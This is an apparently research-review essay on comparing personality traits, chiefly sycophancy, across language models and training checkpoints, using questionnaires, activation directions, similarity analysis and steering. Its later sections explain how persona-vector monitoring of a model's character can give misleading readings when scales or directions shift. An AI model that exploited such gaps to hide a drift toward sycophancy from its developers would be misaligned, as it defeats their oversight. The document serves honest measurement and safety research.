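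In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Serapio-García and colleagues make the main case for using human tests. They argue that a human test can be reliable and valid for a particular model, and that researchers should check this for each model. According to the preprint, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, they gave each model two Big Five tests and 11 related ones under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies, five sets of instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options.

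If two personality tests measure the same trait in a model, a prompt that raises extraversion on one should raise it on the other. The average correlation between the two tests was 0.90 for both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, 0.82 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, and zero for the version of Llama 2 70B without instruction training. In the larger instruction-trained models, higher agreeableness also went with lower aggression, as it does in people. Prompting a model toward a trait also changed the social media posts it wrote.

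These results are good evidence that the scores are not meaningless. But they concern variation within one model, and changing the intercept or unit of the scores does not change a correlation. For example, adding 0.6 to every one of GPT-4o's scores on one test would leave the correlation at 0.90. A test can therefore be valid in each of two models without being invariant between them.

Both camps accept that a useful score should predict behavior. In St John's College, Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts behavior. The evidence that scores do predict behavior is mixed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2026) found that scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality did not align with models' behavior in realistic tasks, and sometimes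 pointed in the opposite direction.

### Tests between models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) built the kind of test that the position paper calls for and used it to compare 25 models from 17 developers. The 300 items cover habits that models actually have, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. Contreras derived five traits from the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

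To check whether this structure depended on any one developer, Contreras left out each developer's models in turn and repeated the analysis. Between 90% and 100% of the items stayed with their original trait. For the trait that changed most in each repetition, the median cosine similarity between the loadings before and after was 0.981. The exception was verbosity, whose similarity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

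This is encouraging evidence of a common structure, but weaker evidence of equal loadings, because removing one developer from a pool of 17 changes the pooled loadings only a little even if that developer's models are unusual. The overall fit was also poor, with a CFI of 0.646, and the check does not test intercepts.

The intercepts appear to differ between models. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but human raters who read its responses put it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as close to average, but the raters put it 1.92 standard deviations above. If the raters were right, both models had unusually low intercepts on guardedness. Across the five traits, the correlation between questionnaire scores and human ratings averaged only 0.09.

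Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to a much larger group of 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so in practice the models had one trait where people have four. Differences between models made up just 3% of the variation in scores, so even with perfect invariance, a ranking on such a test would be based on very small differences.

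Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested structure and loadings using models that imitated real survey participants. In the first of two datasets, the models' structures became more like each other as the descriptions of the participants became more detailed. But none of the models had the same loadings as the human participants in that dataset, and more than half of the items differed significantly, compared with fewer than half in the second dataset. Invariance evidently depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it is risky to apply results from models imitating people to a model's default character.

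### When each model is one respondent

Estimating a loading requires many respondents who differ on the trait, but A is only one model. Researchers have addressed this in several ways, and each changes what the loadings describe.

The simplest method is to run the same test repeatedly with different random seeds. Sühr and colleagues found that, without personas, answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher randomness settings. When answers do vary, they differ because of chance in the choice of words.

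Varying the prompt, as Serapio-García and colleagues did with 1,250 prompts, produces more spread in the scores, but some of that spread may have nothing to do with character. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores were highly sensitive to rewording the questions. People's scores changed little, with agreement between versions of 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

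Personas produce real differences in the trait, but these are differences between characters the same model can play. For example, a model may portray warm people as flatterers, so warmth and sycophancy rise together across its personas. Among models from different developers, the warmer ones might still be less sycophantic. A trait structure that fits the personas would then be wrong for comparing the models.

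The remaining option is to treat each model as one respondent, as Contreras did by weighting the repeated answers so that each model counted once. This captures the differences an auditor cares about, but the sample is small. The factor analysis had only 25 models for 240 items. Models are also not independent respondents. The position paper mentions a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which descend from a few originals. And if model A contributes one row of data, nobody can estimate an intercept for A alone. One can therefore test invariance between the Qwen and Llama families, given enough models in each, but not between two individual models.

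The most sensible way to compare A and B is probably to sample ordinary conversations with each model and treat each conversation as a respondent. The auditor then has to make sure that the conversations vary in sycophancy and cover the same range of situations for both models.

### Ranking traits instead of models

Some tests make the respondent choose between two statements. A general tendency to agree applies to both statements, so it should not affect the choice. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) builds such a test from pairs of statements about different Big Five traits, with the statements in each pair matched for how desirable they sound.

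Trait scores can be ipsative, ranking traits within one model, or normative, ranking models on one trait. Suppose model A would rate itself 4.2 on sycophancy and 3.4 on caution, and model B would rate itself 3.2 and 2.4. Both gaps are 0.8, so an ipsative test puts sycophancy ahead of caution by the same amount for each model. A normative test puts A ahead of B on both traits. A's extra point on each trait may be a real difference or just a greater readiness to agree, and the ipsative test removes it either way.

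An auditor who wants to know which model is more sycophantic therefore needs normative scores. A statistical model of the choices can sometimes recover them, but comparing those scores across language models again requires invariance. Using ipsative scores may not solve the problem for internal readouts, because two traits may lack a common unit and zero point even within a single model.

### What an internal readout would have to satisfy

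The same equation applies to projections, with p in place of the item score:

p = τ + λη + ε

In the rescaled copy, τ and λ are both ten times as large as in the original, so metric and scalar invariance can fail between two models with identical behavior.

Testing configural invariance requires several readings of a trait in each model, used like items on a questionnaire, because a single projection has no structure to test. An auditor might extract one sycophancy direction from workplace scenarios, another from medical ones and a third from family ones. In both models, the three readings should rise and fall together across conversations, and should not simply follow a reading for something else, such as excitability. Passing this test would support the claim that the readings track the same trait in both models, but it would not make their values comparable between models.

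Metric invariance requires that the same increase in sycophancy raise the score by the same amount in models A and B. To test this, the auditor must know that sycophancy has increased equally in both models, and projections can't establish that.

Scalar invariance requires A and B to have equal readings whenever they are equally sycophantic. This is easier to test with questionnaires because the models share the items, so a researcher can provisionally assume that a few items work identically and test the others against those. Two directions extracted separately have no shared items to use this way. They also have no counterpart to a reverse-keyed item. Projecting onto −v only flips the sign of the whole reading, including τ, so 10.6 becomes −10.6 and a misplaced zero goes undetected.

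The auditor can compare readings that are not invariant by finding τ and λ for each model and using them to convert the readings to trait levels. Suppose sycophancy levels of 0 and 1 give average readings of 2 and 5 in A, and of 10 and 40 in B. Then τ is 2 and λ is 3 in A, and τ is 10 and λ is 30 in B. If readings rise linearly between the two levels, a reading of 3.5 in A and one of 25 in B both convert to a sycophancy level of 0.5. The auditor can establish that the levels are 0 and 1 in both models only from evidence outside the activations, such as behavior scored identically in A and B.

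## Whether different models arrange traits in the same way

An auditor who has only the activations of models A and B can't convert readings to trait levels, but can still check whether trait directions are related in the same way in both models. If the warmth direction is close to the sycophancy direction in A but opposite to it in B, the two sycophancy directions probably don't measure the same thing, and comparing readings along them is of little use.

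### Comparing tables instead of axes

The auditor can compute the similarities among many trait directions inside each model and then compare the two sets of similarities. Suppose model A's directions for sycophancy, warmth and bluntness are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each has length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product. Model B's directions can have a different number of entries, because the auditor computes similarities only between directions from the same model.

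| Pair of traits | Cosine in A | Cosine in B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and warmth | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sycophancy and bluntness | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Warmth and bluntness | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99. Neuroscientists use this method, called representational similarity analysis (RSA), to compare brains with artificial networks. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the tables hold dissimilarities and the researcher correlates the ranks of the entries. The ranks in the example agree perfectly.

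Rotating B's activations or making them ten times longer leaves all its cosines unchanged, which is why the method works for two models with no common coordinates or unit. But the correlation also does not change if every cosine in one table is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same number added to it. If every cosine in B were half the corresponding one in A, the correlation would be 1, although B's traits would be much less closely related.

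The method also doesn't measure how strongly a model shows a trait. Suppose someone steers a copy of A toward sycophancy by adding (3, 0) to every activation. Every sycophancy projection rises by 3, but the subtraction that produces the trait directions removes the shift, so the copy's table is identical to the original's. The correlation is 1 even if the copy flatters users far more than the original does.

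With only three traits, two unrelated tables would have their entries in the same order one time in six. More traits make such coincidences rarer, but an ordinary significance test still doesn't apply because the entries aren't independent, since changing one direction changes every entry in its row. The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling the trait names in one table, moving rows and columns together, and recalculating the correlation thousands of times. If almost no shuffle produces a correlation as high as the real one, the agreement is unlikely to be chance. Two tables can pass this test easily and still differ in many places.

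### Agreement between model families

Jeong used RSA to compare directions for 21 emotions, such as "calm" and "hostile", across twelve small models given the same short passages. Among Qwen 2.5, two generations of Llama, SmolLM2 and Mistral, the rank correlations between tables ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with the highest between the two Llamas. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at about 0.20 with every other model. Its activations nearly all point the same way, so Jeong treats the low figure as unreliable rather than as a real difference.

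Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write 2,000 stories for each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it, and fed the stories to versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model's table has 536,130 distinct cosines between concepts. Some concepts could match badly even if the tables matched well overall, so they also compared the tables row by row. Each row holds one concept's similarity to all the others. The median rank correlation between corresponding rows was 0.987. Dispositions such as active listening matched best, at over 0.994, and procedural concepts such as working backward from a goal matched worst, at around 0.87 to 0.90.

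These figures are remarkable, but they may reflect the fact that all the models were given the same texts. If the stories about flattery and the stories about ambition both tend to be set in offices, the two directions may be similar in every model for that reason. Vocabulary is another possible cause. For most pairs, a simple classifier that used only word frequencies could identify almost perfectly which side an English story came from. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten pairs and extracted the Qwen directions again. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals. This suggests that most of the directions don't depend on a few distinctive words, but the plots and settings were still the same for all three models.

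The extraction procedure can matter more than the model. Jeong also extracted emotion directions from text that the models wrote themselves and compared them with those extracted while the models read passages. The tables from the two methods correlated at 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.091 in Mistral 7B, far below the correlations between different models that read the same passages. Even running a model at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision, with the rest of the procedure fixed, gave tables that correlated at 0.527 in Llama and 0.215 in Mistral. An auditor who takes model A's table from one paper and model B's from another could easily mistake a difference in procedure for a difference between models.

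The language and the role also need to match when models are compared. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracted a direction for the usual assistant character from Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, although the directions from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 with each other. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness also depends on which character the model is playing. These differences don't necessarily change how traits are arranged, because if all the trait directions rotate together when the conversation moves into Swahili, the cosines between them stay the same.

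### The Assistant Axis study

Lu and colleagues compared three larger models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) using text that each model had written itself. They asked the models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. For each role, they averaged the activations from the responses in which a judge model found that the model had taken on the role.

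Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to each model's role averages. This finds the direction along which the roles differ most, the first component, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. A role's loading on a component is here the cosine similarity between the two. Components from different models can't be compared directly, but the loadings can, because every model has loadings for the same roles, such as "ghost" and "consultant". They correlated the models' loadings across roles, then repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles.

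| Component | Roles: Qwen and Llama | Roles: Gemma and either of the others | Traits: Qwen and Llama | Traits: Gemma and either of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 | Above 0.81 | Above 0.81 |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 | 0.86 | Above 0.70 |
| Third | 0.56 | Near 0 | 0.91 | Above 0.72 |

In all three models, the first role component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble a chatbot's usual character, such as evaluators and reviewers. The models differ from the second component on. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separates collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, from individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it separates informal roles, such as chef and bartender, from systematic ones, such as theorist.

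The low figures for Gemma may exaggerate the difference. When two components account for similar amounts of variation, a small change in the data can swap or mix them. Gemma's second component could then resemble a blend of Qwen's second and fourth, and comparing the two second components would miss most of the similarity. Correlating the full tables of cosines avoids this problem.

Even when loadings correlate highly between models, the number of dimensions that matter can differ. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

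Scherbakov and colleagues found closer agreement when they ran a similar analysis on their 1,036 concepts. The six leading components matched in order across their three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. Telling people what they want to hear falls near one end of a component they call authenticity. The shared stories probably explain some of the difference in agreement between the two studies, but the studies also used different models and lists of concepts.

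### Where the default assistant sits

Lu and colleagues also located each model's default assistant, the character it plays when nobody asks for another, among the roles. They projected its average activation onto a component and calculated

position = (p_default − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest projections of any role. A position of 0 puts the assistant level with the lowest role and 1 with the highest. The default assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component. On the next nine components it was nowhere near the ends, at a distance of 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer one.

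This finding led them to define the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average activation across the roles that the model fully played. They recommend this difference over the first component for other models, where the first component may capture something else.

The position formula cancels out any change of unit or zero point, but it does not solve the auditor's problem, because the ends of the scale are the most extreme roles that each model happened to play. The same rescaling puts questionnaire answers on a range from 0 to 100, but the ends of a questionnaire's scale are the same for every model. Suppose that, on some common scale of sycophancy, A's roles run from 0 to 10 and B's from 0 to 20. Default assistants at 5 in A and 10 in B would both have a position of 0.5, although B's is twice as sycophantic. Adding a more extreme role to the list would also change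 the other positions.

The roles near the ends differ between models. Gemma and Llama have none of the same roles among the five closest to the assistant-like end of the first component. Gemma's five include engineer and forecaster, while Llama's include interpreter and tutor.

Lu and colleagues describe Gemma's default assistant as appearing "emotionally regulated and systematic", Qwen's as pedagogical and thoughtful, and Llama's as socially intelligent and warm. These descriptions come from the top of each model's list of 240 traits, ranked by cosine similarity to its default assistant. They are therefore ipsative, meaning they compare traits within a model, and can't show whether Gemma is the calmest of the three. "Calm" might top Gemma's list with a cosine of 0.30 and come twelfth in Llama's with 0.35. The lists also overlap more than the descriptions suggest, since "generous" is among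 the top five for both Qwen and Llama.

### Comparison with human ratings

Human judgments provide a reference that doesn't come from any model. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used website ratings in which 3.4 million volunteers scored fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. They made a table by correlating the average ratings for each pair of scales across 2,000 characters. Bravery and kindness are close in this table if characters whom people rate as brave also tend to get high ratings for kindness.

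They used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct for the model's table. They told it to be, for example, Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and asked what it would do in ten situations. After a judge model filtered the responses, they extracted one direction for each of 385 traits in the usual way.

The Mantel correlation between the two tables, over 73,920 pairs of traits, was 0.765. In 10,000 shuffles, the correlation was typically within 0.01 of zero and never came close to 0.765. Synonyms could account for some of the agreement, since any competent model will place "kind" near "compassionate". Geng and colleagues therefore grouped traits whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more, positively or negatively, and left out all pairs within a group. The correlation fell only to 0.708.

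The character names are a more serious concern. Qwen's training data presumably contains many people's descriptions of Petyr Baelish, so using him to elicit cunning may introduce the human associations that the study was meant to detect. Geng and colleagues repeated the extraction without names. On the 220 traits where both methods worked, the correlation was 0.635 without names and 0.775 with them. The names therefore increase the agreement, but most of it remains without them.

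The gap between 0.765 and 1 comes partly from scales that have little to do with character, such as "Coke" to "Pepsi", where the model's row hardly resembled the human one. The median correlation between rows was 0.80. Noisy ratings don't explain the gap, because tables from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at 0.998.

Geng and colleagues expect other models to have the same structure, but they tested only one. Even if a second model matched the human table equally well, the two models might not match each other closely. If two tables each correlate at r with a third, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1, which is 0.17 for r = 0.765.

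### How the choice of traits affects the result

Any figure for agreement also depends on which traits are compared. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared three sets of traits in three model families by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in a set divided by the number of traits. For the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types, which come from psychological tests, the effective rank was 97–99%, so the directions were almost at right angles. For an ad hoc list of traits, it was 85%. The pattern depended mainly on the set of traits, not on the model.

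If the trait directions are nearly independent, both RSA tables fill with entries close to 0. The remaining variation is then largely noise, so the correlation between the tables can be low even when the two models arrange the traits identically. If the list is full of synonyms and opposites, the correlation will be high for nearly any two models. An auditor should choose traits that are related to sycophancy to varying degrees and use the same list for every pair of models.

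Researchers disagree, however, on whether the Big Five directions are independent. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found them roughly at right angles in Llama 3.3 70B, using regression to fit each direction to the trait scores of characters the model was playing. But *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found clear correlations, for instance between agreeableness and openness. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) did too, using contrasting examples of high and low trait levels in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. How correlated the directions are evidently depends on more than the set of traits, and the extraction method is probably another factor.

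Independent directions don't guarantee independent behavior either. When Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama along openness, the judge's neuroticism score changed by 3.5 points on a five-point scale, more than the openness score did. Making the directions orthogonal reduced this side effect only to 3.0 points. The largest side effect fell on the same trait in the two models for only one of the five steering directions, conscientiousness, although Bhandari and colleagues describe such dependencies as largely consistent between the models.

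An auditor interested in sycophancy should check how it relates to each of the other traits, as well as comparing the whole table of trait similarities. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) compared a sycophancy direction with directions for the six HEXACO domains in four small Llama and Qwen models. In preliminary results, the sycophancy direction aligned most strongly with extraversion. It also had a notable correlation with Honesty-Humility, which is odd because people who score low on that domain tend to flatter others. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, one part of the domain, may encourage sycophancy. If so, sycophancy could relate to other traits in much the same way in two models, but differently in people.

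### Same structure, different levels

Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that one of their three models can stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts lie near each other. That seems fair. Similar structure also gives some reason to hope that a fitted activation map could carry a direction from one model to another. But it does not imply that the models have similar levels of any trait, and in practice models with similar structure can behave very differently.

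Jeong found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B were at opposite extremes on a behavioral test of compliance. Qwen was "epistemically yielding", which sounds close to sycophancy, and Llama was firm. Their emotion tables nevertheless correlated at 0.81. Emotions are not the same as compliance, so the two models could still differ in how they arrange traits closer to sycophancy.

In the Assistant Axis study, the component on which the models agreed most closely also affected each model differently. Lu and colleagues steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma away from the assistant end while asking them to play roles. Llama was the most likely to give up its identity as an assistant, and it took on human and nonhuman characters about equally often. Qwen tended to claim to be a person, with a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters. Bhandari and colleagues found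 an even larger difference with neuroticism. Steering in opposite directions produced scores 3.1 points apart in Llama but only 0.7 apart in Ministral.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured trait levels directly by having a judge model score 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added little. Of 17 traits describing behavior toward patients in therapy, the same six were natural in both models. Of 19 general traits, such as optimism and assertiveness, three were natural in Qwen and seven in gpt-oss. The judge was gpt-oss itself, which may have favored its own responses. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on a third model and found similar patterns, but that check could not detect a bias toward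 its own responses.

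## Using one trait direction across checkpoints of the same model

The auditor may also want to compare two checkpoints of the same model, for example to find out whether model A became more sycophantic between January and March. This is the most favorable case for internal readouts. January's direction has the same number of dimensions as March's activations, and since the March checkpoint was trained from January's weights, each number in an activation probably still plays a similar role. A researcher can therefore project March's activations onto January's direction and get a number that might measure sycophancy.

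In 2025, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* proposed measuring how strongly a model's persona vectors activate during training, so that developers can notice when its character shifts toward an unwanted trait. Whether this works depends on how well a direction found at one checkpoint represents the same trait at others.

### Steering, classification and scores

A claim that January's direction "transfers" to March can mean three different things:

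- Steering transfer: adding January's direction to March's activations makes March's responses more sycophantic.
- Classification transfer: projections onto January's direction separate sycophantic text from candid text when March processes it.
- Score transfer: a given reading along January's direction corresponds to the same level of sycophancy in both checkpoints.

The auditor can subtract January's reading from March's and treat the difference as a change in sycophancy only if score transfer holds. Score transfer requires τ and λ in the equation p = τ + λη + ε to be the same at both checkpoints, while classification requires only that λ remain positive and large compared with the error.

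Suppose candid responses score about 1 along the January checkpoint's direction and sycophantic ones about 5, but in the March checkpoint they score 11 and 31 along that same direction. The direction still separates the two kinds perfectly, and steering along it may work too. But a score of 11, which would have meant extreme sycophancy in January, now means a candid response.

A steering test can't reveal this problem, because it compares a judge's grades with and without the push and doesn't involve any readings.

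### Steering a finished assistant with early directions

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the most thorough test of steering transfer between checkpoints. They tried to extract directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) from each of 17 OLMo-3-7B checkpoints. They took nine of these from the first 100 billion tokens of a run of about 6 trillion because they expected traits to form early. To measure a direction's effect, they sampled ten responses to each of 20 neutral prompts not used in the extraction, then subtracted the judge's average grade without steering from the average with steering.

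The first usable directions appeared at 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model's text was incoherent or didn't show the trait, so there were no responses to average. The model may have represented the traits earlier, so the directions formed by 0.22% at the latest. The traits developed at different speeds. Evil reached its full steering effect almost at once, while humor was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining.

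Specificity controls tested whether an unrelated direction of equal size has the same effect. One control used random directions, and another repeated the extraction after randomly swapping the "trait" and "opposite" labels on the responses. Across five checkpoints, the real directions had 3 to 10 times the effect of the controls. For sycophancy, most of the controls lowered the judge's grade, while the real direction raised it by as much as 42.5 points.

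Next, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used directions from pretraining to steer the checkpoints saved after each later stage of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two answers.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check.

Trait directions taken from the first 100 billion tokens of training still steered the finished assistant, although later directions generally had a larger effect. The researchers scaled the steering strength to the activation length of the checkpoint being tested, so differences in that length can't explain the results.

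SFT reduced the steering effect only for impoliteness, presumably because the example answers were polite. DPO reduced the effects for evil and sycophancy, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the traits and later training "only tunes" their strength.

The finding about DPO seems well supported, since the checkpoints before and after it received the same prompts in the same chat format. The comparison between pretraining and SFT is less controlled, because the pretrained model continued sentences about Alex while the later checkpoints answered questions as an assistant. Steering toward evil appeared to work better after SFT. The paper attributes this to directions being easier to extract from models that follow instructions, but that explanation doesn't apply to the transfer experiment, where all the directions came from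 pretraining.

A smaller steering effect also doesn't mean that the model has less of the trait. If steering toward sycophancy has less effect on a model after DPO, the training may have made the model more candid, or it may only have made it harder to steer.

### Why a cosine of 0.3 can be enough for steering

The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The directions changed most across the early checkpoints and then settled, and those from neighboring checkpoints were always fairly similar. A similarity of 0.3 means the directions are more than 70 degrees apart, but it is still far above chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero.

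A push of length 1 along the early direction combines a push of 0.3 along the final direction with a push of 0.95 perpendicular to it (0.3² + 0.95² ≈ 1). If the perpendicular part has little effect on the judge's grade, a strong enough push along the early direction will still make the text more sycophantic.

Reading is more demanding, because whatever the activation contains in the sideways direction goes into the reading:

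p_early = 0.3 × p_final + 0.95 × p_side

If activations vary equally and independently along the final direction and the sideways one, the correlation between the early and final readings is 0.3, so the two share only 9% of their variance. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured steering effects and angles but not this correlation, so their results show that steering transfers, but not whether classification or scores do.

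### The replication on Apertus-8B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with different training data and a different tokenizer. Its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so they could not test the 0.22% figure. They did find usable directions in that checkpoint, and these directions turned less over the rest of pretraining than OLMo's had, as one would expect if most of the turning happens early.

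Directions from early checkpoints generally steered the finished Apertus assistant too, but directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of the 15-trillion-token run had almost no effect on it. Directions for sycophancy and impoliteness from the same period mostly still worked. So if one trait's direction still steers a later checkpoint, that is weak evidence that another trait's direction will, even between the same two checkpoints.

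Apertus also seemed to lose less of its steerability in later training than OLMo did. However, the researchers chose new steering strengths for the finished assistants. In Apertus, they raised the strength from 0.2 on the pretrained checkpoints to 0.5 on the assistant for sycophancy, and from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness. For evil in OLMo, they raised it only from 0.5 to 0.55. Some of the difference between the models may come from the stronger steering of the Apertus assistant.

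### Three reasons a reading can change

Suppose the average reading of A's default responses rises from 1 in January to 2 in March. Organizational researchers met the same problem with questionnaires that employees fill in before and after a program of change. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976), in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs*, distinguished three kinds of change. Suppose an employee rates a manager's openness as 3 before a training course and 4 after it:

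- Alpha change means that the manager has become more open and the employee uses the scale as before.
- Beta change means that the employee's scale has shifted or stretched, so that the same behavior now earns a 4.
- Gamma change means that the employee now understands "openness" differently, perhaps as sharing information instead of listening.

For a trait reading, alpha change is a change in the trait level η, beta change is a change in τ or λ, and gamma change means that the direction now tracks something else, at least in part. These changes can occur together. An auditor who looks only at the rise from 1 to 2 can't tell which have occurred.

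Both beta and gamma change are likely during training. Activation lengths in OLMo varied widely between checkpoints, especially early ones, which suggests beta change because it alters the unit of a raw projection. The low cosine between early and late directions suggests gamma change, as do the responses used to extract them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had another model label the sycophantic responses according to whether they validated someone's emotions, avoided a direct answer, or accepted a doubtful premise. Indirect answers became steadily less common over OLMo's pretraining, so an early sycophancy direction may reflect evasiveness more than a late one does. However, the frequencies of the other types were fairly stable, and the decline in indirect answers did not appear in Apertus.

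### A fixed direction and a re-extracted one

The auditor can keep using January's direction or extract a new one from the March checkpoint. In a two-dimensional example, A's January responses average (0, 0) when candid, (4, 0) when sycophantic and (1, 0) by default. The trait direction is the sycophantic average minus the candid one, so the default reading is 1, a quarter of the way from candid to sycophantic. The other rows are four possible versions of the March checkpoint.

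| Case | Candid average | Sycophantic average | Default average | Reading on January's direction | Reading on the checkpoint's own direction | Default's position between candid and sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| March, more sycophantic (alpha) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| March, scale stretched (beta) | (0, 0) | (8, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
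| March, zero moved (beta) | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| March, direction turned (gamma) | (0, 0) | (2.4, 3.2) | (2, −0.25) | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The reading on January's direction doubles in all four March cases, although the model has become more sycophantic in only one of them. Extracting a new direction corrects the reading only in the case where the direction has turned, so that the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. In that case, January's direction would still separate March's sycophantic responses from its candid ones, by 2.4 instead of 4, and would probably still steer the model. An auditor who checked only separation and steering would not notice that the direction had turned.

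The last column reliably tracks changes in sycophancy only if the candid and sycophantic averages represent the same levels of sycophancy in both months. In the stretched case, March might instead be better at playing a sycophant, so that its sycophantic responses are twice as sycophantic as January's. The scale would then be unchanged, and the rise in the default reading from 1 to 2 would reflect a real increase in sycophancy. The activations are identical under both explanations, so they don't show which is correct.

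The usual extraction method keeps every response that the judge grades above 50, so the sycophantic responses could average 60 in one checkpoint and 95 in the next. An auditor should save the grades along with each direction and use both directions on both checkpoints. A low cosine between the two directions is a warning of gamma change. If the distance between the two average activations changes without a matching change in the grades, that suggests beta change.

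### Directions that depend on the character

A direction can also change without any training, because it depends on the character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the effects of steering differed more between two characters when their directions differed more. Directions from one character also varied in how well they detected the trait in another. The paper warns that readings may become less reliable as a model moves away from its default assistant character, when a developer would most want to monitor it.

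This matters for checkpoints because training often changes the default character. If model A answers as a cheerful tutor in January and a terse analyst in March, the two sycophancy directions may differ just because of that change. An auditor can roughly estimate this effect by extracting sycophancy directions for both characters from the January checkpoint. If those differ as much as the January and March directions do, the change of character may fully explain the difference between checkpoints.

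*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found a more stable direction. It trained linear classifiers on activations from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A classifier trained on the default assistant also predicted the choices of very different characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. In Gemma, steering along the classifier's direction changed the choices.

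Both papers can be right, because the best direction may differ between characters while a single direction still works reasonably well for all of them, much as early OLMo directions steered the finished assistant. Preferences may also differ from traits such as assertiveness. Predicting a choice between two tasks only requires the preferred task to get a higher reading for the character who is choosing, so the result doesn't show that a reading of 3 means the same for an assistant and a villain.

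### A direction borrowed from a fine-tuned variant

Extraction sometimes fails because the model won't produce examples of the trait, as Zeng and colleagues found in their 53-trait audit of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already expressed it strongly without steering, steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points, and intractable if steering added less than 10 points or extraction failed.

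| Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior toward therapy patients (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General traits (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
| Teaching children (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

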